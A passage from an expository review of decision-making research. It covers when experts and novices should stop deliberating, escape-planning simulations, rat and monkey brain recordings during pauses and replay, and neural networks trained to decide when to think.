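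A novice's first idea might be worth only 70 even after it passes the check. Working out an alternative like the one above would then gain about 6 points, so the novice should compare the two. Novices can therefore be wrong to copy an expert who is right to consider only one option. By the same reasoning, experts should compare options when their first idea is poor, the situation is unfamiliar or delay does little harm, as the players in Moxley's experiment did with difficult positions.

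The recognition-primed model has no standard for how good an idea must be or how thoroughly it must be checked. Unless researchers set one in advance, almost any action a commander takes will count as the first workable one. As with satisficing in general, a stricter test would vary the penalty for delay and measure whether experts reject more of their first ideas when they have more time.

### When options, probabilities and goals are unclear

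In the example, the commander has a list of options, a probability for each result and a single scale of value. Klein objects that real decisions often come with none of these. He concluded from his field studies that experts did not generate and compare a set of options, or estimate probabilities or utilities. This is compatible with the formal models if it describes only what people consciously do. Russek and colleagues, for instance, claim only that players act roughly as if they weighed benefits against drawbacks, and leave open how they do so. But Klein's objection also applies to researchers, who need the options, probabilities and values to work out when someone ought to stop.

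Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013), in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, also object that most theories of decision begin with a fixed set of options. In their model, beliefs give rise to goals, goals to options, and options to commitments, which may lead to new decisions. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient is losing weight for no obvious reason adopts the goal of finding the cause, thinks of possible causes and then decides what further information to get. The model describes where options come from, but not how long the doctor should keep trying to think of more.

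In models of search, a person drawing offers doesn't need to know what the next one will be, and thinking of a plan can be treated the same way. Suppose that, in similar situations, another minute of thought has produced a better plan one time in five, and that the better plan has been worth 10 points more. Another minute is then worth 2 points, even though the commander can't list the plans that might come to mind. This estimate works only if past situations are a good guide to the present one. In a situation unlike any other, the commander may have no idea how likely a better plan is.

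When nobody knows a probability, modellers can either assign probabilities to its possible values, as in the models where viewers don't know how hard each trial is, or accept a range. If the chance that another minute produces a plan 10 points better could be anything from 5% to 40%, the minute is worth between 0.5 and 4 points. When a minute's delay loses 2 points, the permissive rule that Bradley and Steele propose allows the commander either to act or to keep thinking. The theory can rule out some choices, such as continuing when the delay loses 5 points, but it doesn't identify a single best time to stop.

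Unclear goals are harder to deal with, because the 10 points in this example already assume an answer to what matters. A commander may not have settled how to weigh the people inside a building against the safety of the crew and the houses next door. A model can treat this as uncertainty about utility, so that thinking about priorities has value whenever it might change the plan. This helps explain why someone might pause before choosing between two well-understood actions, but not whether the pause was too long, since that depends on which priorities are right. The rules of chess define success, but Klein and Wright acknowledge that many of the tasks they study have no correct solution, which makes performance hard to evaluate.

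## Pauses, mental sweeps and commitment in animals and in the brain

Rats often pause where a path divides, and electrodes can show which places their brain activity represents during the pause. This lets researchers study planning without hiding information that participants must click to reveal. Researchers have also recorded brain activity in monkeys during the last moments before a choice.

### When planning helps a fleeing animal

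In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal trying to reach safety across a 15-by-15 grid. A predator about one and a half times as fast chased it three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. When the prey planned, it imagined up to 5,000 future situations before each move. This let it look about six moves ahead, although safety was at least 14 moves away. When it acted from habit, it picked a route that had led to safety before and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did.

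In open grids, the prey survived more often if it could see further, but habit did about as well as planning at every visual range. In grids with obstacles, planning did better than habit only at intermediate levels of clutter, which on the researchers' measure meant obstacles on about 8% to 15% of the squares. There was no significant difference at 5% or less, or at 19% to 32%. Planning also needed long sight. In the grids with the most varied escape routes, prey that planned but could see only five squares or fewer did no better than long-sighted prey acting from habit.

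To see why, suppose the bird can escape through either of two gaps in the hedge, and a hawk is equally likely to be near either one. The bird survives 80% of the time if it takes the gap away from the hawk and 20% of the time if it takes the other. It therefore survives half the time if it always uses the same gap, and 80% of the time if it sees the hawk and plans around it. Planning doesn't help if the bird can't see the hawk, or if the hedge has only one gap. In the simulations, open grids were like a hedge with one gap, because the best routes ran along the edges no matter where the predator was.

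Some features of the simulation favoured planning. The prey knew the layout and the predator's way of moving exactly, and the predator waited while the prey planned, so planning took no time. The simulated habit was also unusually rigid. A more flexible habit, which stores a value for each action in each situation, could send the prey left when the predator is on the right. But with 225 squares for each animal, there are about 50,000 combinations of positions, and a prey animal can't survive many encounters to learn from.

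Even where planning helped, the prey did not need to plan all the time. In *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (2019), the same researchers had the prey plan only when moving from sheltered squares to open, well-connected ones. It acted from habit 75% to 85% of the time, and its survival rate was only 9% lower than with constant planning. Such a rule avoids the regress because the animal only has to recognise the edge of open ground. However, the researchers gave the prey an exact measure of how well connected each square was.

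### From the simulation to evolution

Mugan and MacIver also propose that the move from water to land helped planning evolve. Animals can see about 100 times further in air than in water, and some land habitats have the patchy cover that made planning useful in the simulation. Mugan and MacIver compared the pattern of gaps in each grid with published measurements of seagrass beds, reefs, rangelands and forests. The grids where planning worked better than habit fell within the range for land and resembled savanna.

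The simulation shows that planning could have helped a land animal in the right habitat, but it can't show that planning evolved for this reason. Many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that they plan, so being able to see far is probably not enough. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may also require a large, warm brain that computes quickly. They think planning probably began with slower problems, such as finding a way around a predator's den, and only later became fast enough for a chase. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) proposes that the pausing associated with planning arose in early mammals, long after the move to land.

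Experiments on living animals give more direct evidence that complicated surroundings affect planning. Mugan, Hoffman and Redish (2024), in *Environmental complexity modulates information processing and the balance between decision-making systems*, recorded brain activity in rats that foraged under changing rules in mazes of varying complexity. In more complex mazes, the rats' behaviour varied more, and their brain activity ran through longer sequences of places they were not visiting at the time. That fits the simulation, though it doesn't show that the rats gained anything from the longer sequences. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) reports that mice learned the structure of a new maze in their first session and used it to reach goals that changed on every trial. Planning would produce this behaviour too, but the study doesn't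 establish the mechanism.

### Rats that look back and forth

Psychologists in the 1930s used the term vicarious trial and error for the way rats pause at a choice point and look from one path to the other. The name suggests that a rat tries out the paths in its head. Rats tend to pause like this when they know their surroundings but do not yet know what to do in them.

Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, trained rats to find cereal in one of four boxes at the ends of a branching maze. Once a rat had found the cereal, the cereal stayed in that box for nine more trials before being moved to another. Rats with undamaged brains looked back and forth more before finding the cereal than afterwards, when they often ran straight to it.

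Stopping to think before it has found the food can help a rat remember which boxes it has already checked, even though its memory can't reveal which box is the right one. If the food is equally likely to be in any of the four boxes, a rat that never rechecks a box needs 2.5 visits on average to find it, compared with 4 for a rat that picks a box at random each time.

Pausing returns when a familiar situation changes. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* (2022) describes an experiment in which Adam Steiner and David Redish switched the rewarded arm of a maze, and the rats began to pause again. In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (2018), Hasz and Redish gave rats two choices in a row. A mixture of planning and habit explained the rats' behaviour better than either did alone. Their *Corrigendum* (2018), which corrects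 a mistake in the original abstract, reports that rats paused less at the first choice as they repeated it. At the second choice, they paused more only after the first had led somewhere unexpected.

The models of planning and habit predict this pattern, provided that a surprise makes well-practised values uncertain again. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, reproduced the early part of it in a simulated maze, where the agent imagined journeys early in learning but soon stopped.

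*Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people moving past a series of offers in a virtual environment paused longer and turned back and forth more when an offer was close to the lowest they would accept. Rats and mice also take longer over such offers. These pauses don't show that the animal stops deliberating at the right time, because a threshold that never falls would also produce them.

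### Sweeps and replay

The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers can record many of these cells at once and estimate which place their activity represents at each moment, which is usually the animal's own position. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats paused at the choice point in a maze where a wrong turn mattered most, the represented position moved ahead of them, first along one path and then along the other.

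These sweeps follow the theta rhythm, a wave of electrical activity that repeats about six to ten times a second. In each cycle, a sweep starts near the rat's position and moves forward. It follows only one path, so the rat seems to consider paths one at a time, as in models of tree search. A two-second pause has room for about 12 to 20 sweeps. When the reward at the goal takes longer to arrive, the forward part of each cycle lasts longer. But not every sweep is a plan, and *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* (2019) notes that some run through places behind the rat, and that a sweep's direction depends on where the rat is in the maze and how fast it is running.

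Replay happens mostly when the animal is resting, eating or asleep, during brief bursts of fast activity called sharp-wave ripples. In recordings that Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki published in 2007, replay tended to go forwards along a track before a rat ran it, and backwards from the reward after the run.

The theory of gain and need, described earlier, predicts both forward and backward replay. It favours backward replay after a reward because each update depends on the one before. For example, if a rat finds food at the end of a ten-place track, updating the eighth place before the ninth would change nothing, because the rat's stored value for the ninth is still too low.

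### When disruption leads to more pausing

Evidence is mixed on whether damaging the hippocampus makes rats pause less, as might be expected if rats pause to simulate their options and the hippocampus runs the simulation. An early study by Hu and Amsel found that damage temporarily reduced pausing while rats learned to tell a black curtain from a white one. Bett and colleagues used a more selective method of damage and found no effect on pausing in a similar task.

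In the maze with four boxes, the six rats with hippocampal damage went to more wrong boxes than the five undamaged rats, both before and after finding the food. But the two groups paused about equally often overall. Only the undamaged rats paused significantly more before finding the food than afterwards. This is weak evidence that the damage removed the difference, because an effect can be significant in one small group and not in another by chance. Both groups paused most often on the first trial after finding the food, so the damaged rats still paused less as the choice became familiar.

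In other experiments, disrupting the hippocampus has made rats pause more. Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016) found this when they interrupted sharp-wave ripples (*Interplay between Hippocampal Sharp-Wave-Ripple Events and Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*). This may be because replay at the reward site prepares the next choice, so a rat without that replay has more to work out at the choice point.

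A rat might also pause for longer because its thoughts have become less informative. Suppose it chooses a path once thoughts favouring that path outnumber the rest by two. If each thought is right 80% of the time, the rat needs 2.9 thoughts on average and chooses the wrong path 6% of the time. If damage lowers the accuracy of each thought to 60%, it needs 3.8 thoughts on average and chooses the wrong path 31% of the time. But a rat that could tell its thoughts had become nearly useless should think less, so this explanation only works if its stopping rule doesn't adjust to the damage.

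Pausing may also begin outside the hippocampus. In 2019, Schmidt, Duin and Redish reported that temporarily inactivating part of the medial prefrontal cortex made rats pause less and impaired the hippocampal sweeps. In Mugan and colleagues' experiment, activity in a nearby area predicted how much the hippocampus represented places away from the rat, and inactivating the medial prefrontal cortex made the rats slower to adapt. Both results are consistent with the frontal cortex helping to determine when to plan and the hippocampus generating the imagined journeys. The length of a pause is an unreliable measure of how much planning took place, and *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* likewise treats pausing as related to deliberation but not necessarily the same thing.

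### Whether replay is planning

Some evidence suggests that animals use replay to plan. Replay often begins at the animal's current position and predicts where the animal will go next, and it can combine parts of different journeys into a new path. Disrupting replay also makes some tasks harder for rats to learn. But an animal might replay a path because it has already decided to take it. Replay could also serve mainly to preserve memories, which would explain why much of it occurs during sleep.

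Jensen and colleagues tried to separate replay's effect on a decision from the decision's effect on replay. They reanalysed 37 recording sessions with rats that had to return repeatedly to a home location in a maze. When a replay reached home without passing through a wall, the rat was more likely to take the first step of the replayed path. When a rat had at least three replays in a row before setting off, the later ones reached the goal more often than the first, as they would if each replay improved the plan. Neither pattern appeared when the rat did not yet know where the reward was.

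The improvement from the first replay to the second was not statistically significant, but the improvement from the first to the third was clearer. The increase may also be partly due to when rats stop replaying. If a rat tends to stop once a path reaches the goal, a second or third replay will occur mainly when earlier ones have failed, which could distort the comparison between first and later replays. Jensen and colleagues consider this less likely because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway. Because of this wait, the experiment also provides little evidence about how rats weigh thinking against lost time. They could plan without delaying the next reward, and how long they stayed did not depend on how far away home was.

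Replay may serve both planning and memory. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people's brain activity before a choice replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning would help more. After people saw the result, replay favoured paths they had visited less recently, which may help keep those memories from fading. Need is greatest for the places an agent expects to visit most, so it does not easily explain this second finding unless people expected to return to the neglected paths soon. A rule for when to stop planning may therefore apply to replay before a choice but not after it.

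### Signals before a commitment

Researchers trying to find out why deliberation ends have looked for brain activity that predicts whether an animal will look again or choose. Much of this work concerns the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the frontal lobes. In an experiment that Frederic Stoll and colleagues published in 2016, monkeys could interrupt their task to check a gauge that showed how close they were to a large bonus. They checked more often as the bonus came nearer, and the activity of cingulate cells predicted a check up to two trials in advance.

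White and colleagues reported in 2019 that cingulate activity also predicted when monkeys would move their eyes to information that resolved their uncertainty about a reward, and did so earlier than activity in connected regions deeper in the brain. Disrupting this network with drugs reduced the monkeys' motivation to seek information. This is evidence that the network helps cause looking, but an animal might look less because it is less curious, not because it needs less evidence before choosing.

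In a 2018 study by Laurence Hunt and colleagues, monkeys uncovered information about two options piece by piece and chose when they were ready. Activity in the cingulate cortex tracked whether each new piece confirmed or contradicted the monkey's belief about which option to choose, and the same pattern rose just before the monkey committed to a choice.

Such a rise could mean that the activity represents accumulating support for a choice and that the monkey acts when it reaches a threshold. It could also mean that the monkey has already decided and is preparing to move. People, for instance, often look at the option they have chosen after deciding. An experimenter could test these explanations by raising or lowering the activity while the monkey is still looking. If the activity triggers the choice, raising it should make the monkey choose after fewer looks, and lowering it should make the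 monkey look more. If the activity only follows the decision, changing it should not affect the number of looks.

Evidence from people is similar but weaker. *Medial frontal cortex activity predicts information sampling in economic choice* (2021) describes brain scans of 24 people. Activity in the medial frontal cortex at first seemed to reflect how hard each choice was. Once the analysis included whether the person went on to gather more information, the activity predicted further sampling, and its link with difficulty was no longer significant. A nearby area also seemed to respond when new evidence confirmed a belief, but this result was not significant after correcting for the number of brain locations tested. The Baylor College of Medicine blog From The Labs describes another human study, in which the cingulate helped determine when priorities should change while the hippocampus tracked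 possible future states.

Average activity can also rise gradually when each decision is sudden. Suppose activity jumps from low to high on every trial, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in the last 400 milliseconds before the response. The average over many trials will then rise in a straight line. To tell when a commitment occurred, researchers therefore have to find the change on each trial.

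Thomas Luo, Carlos Brody and colleagues did this in a 2025 study. Rats heard clicks on their left and right and had to choose the side with more clicks. The researchers recorded from hundreds of cells at once in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a region beneath it. At first, the clicks drove the activity. Then the activity changed abruptly, and the clicks had little influence on it from then on. The researchers took this change to be the moment of commitment, and found that clicks before it affected the rat's choice while clicks after it had little effect. This is better evidence of when deliberation ends than a movement or a pause, although it doesn't show what triggered the change. The experimenters also controlled how long the clicks went on, so the rats could not save time by deciding early.

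### Networks that learn when to think

Two computer models suggest how a brain could learn when to stop thinking without working out the value of each thought. Jensen and colleagues trained a neural network to reach a goal in a small maze as many times as possible in 20 seconds. At each point it could take a real step, which used 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route of up to eight steps, which used 120, so imagining a route was worthwhile if it saved more than 0.3 real steps on average. The network became more likely to take the first step of an imagined route if that route reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't.

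The network received no instructions about when to simulate routes, but after eight million practice games it did so mostly at the start of a trial and when it was far from the goal. The 94 people who played the same game also thought longest in these situations. When the researchers prevented the simulations or moved them to random moments, the network reached the goal less often. It had therefore learned when simulating routes was useful, though these tests don't show that it spent exactly the right amount of time doing so.

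The network did not predict very accurately how long people would think before individual moves. Its tendency to think had a correlation of 0.19 with people's thinking times, compared with 0.27 for the distance to the goal alone. Controlling for distance reduced the network's correlation to 0.07, which is more than chance would produce but leaves most of the variation unexplained. People also understood the game from written instructions, so they must either have learned when to think by a different method from the network's or already had the skill.

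This network learned whether to think, but it couldn't choose what to think about. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained one that could. In a version of the snack experiment with the same kinds of penalty as before, the network either chose which snack to consider next or took one. It learned to concentrate on the two leading snacks, as an ideal chooser does. The researchers could read each snack's estimated value and the precision of that estimate almost perfectly from the network's internal activity. The network had therefore learned to track a belief state that wasn't built into it.

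Chen and colleagues then compared the network with recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that represents how valuable options are. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis had made these recordings while monkeys chose between two pictures associated with different rewards. During a choice, the activity alternated between representing the value of the picture the monkey would choose and the value of the other. The network's activity did the same when it learned the task. In both the monkeys and the network, the activity represented the option they would choose for more of the time. Switches were less frequent when that option was more valuable, and more frequent when the rejected option was more valuable and before errors.

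In a second set of recordings, monkeys had to look directly at each option to evaluate it. Their brain activity reflected the value of the first option they looked at, then the value of the second, and the network showed the same order. This supports the idea that orbitofrontal activity changes as the animal considers one option after another. But many models that consider options in turn and take longer over close choices might produce similar patterns. The sizes of the effects also differed. For example, the value of the chosen option affected switching about three times as strongly in the network as in the monkeys.

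The comparison is better evidence of what the monkeys were considering than of why they stopped. In the first task, a monkey had to look at a picture for a minimum time to choose it, and Chen and colleagues imitated this by making the network take a minimum number of samples before it could choose. A stricter test would increase the monkeys' penalty for each further moment of thought, retrain the network with the same penalty, and check whether the monkeys and the network shorten their deliberation by the same amount.
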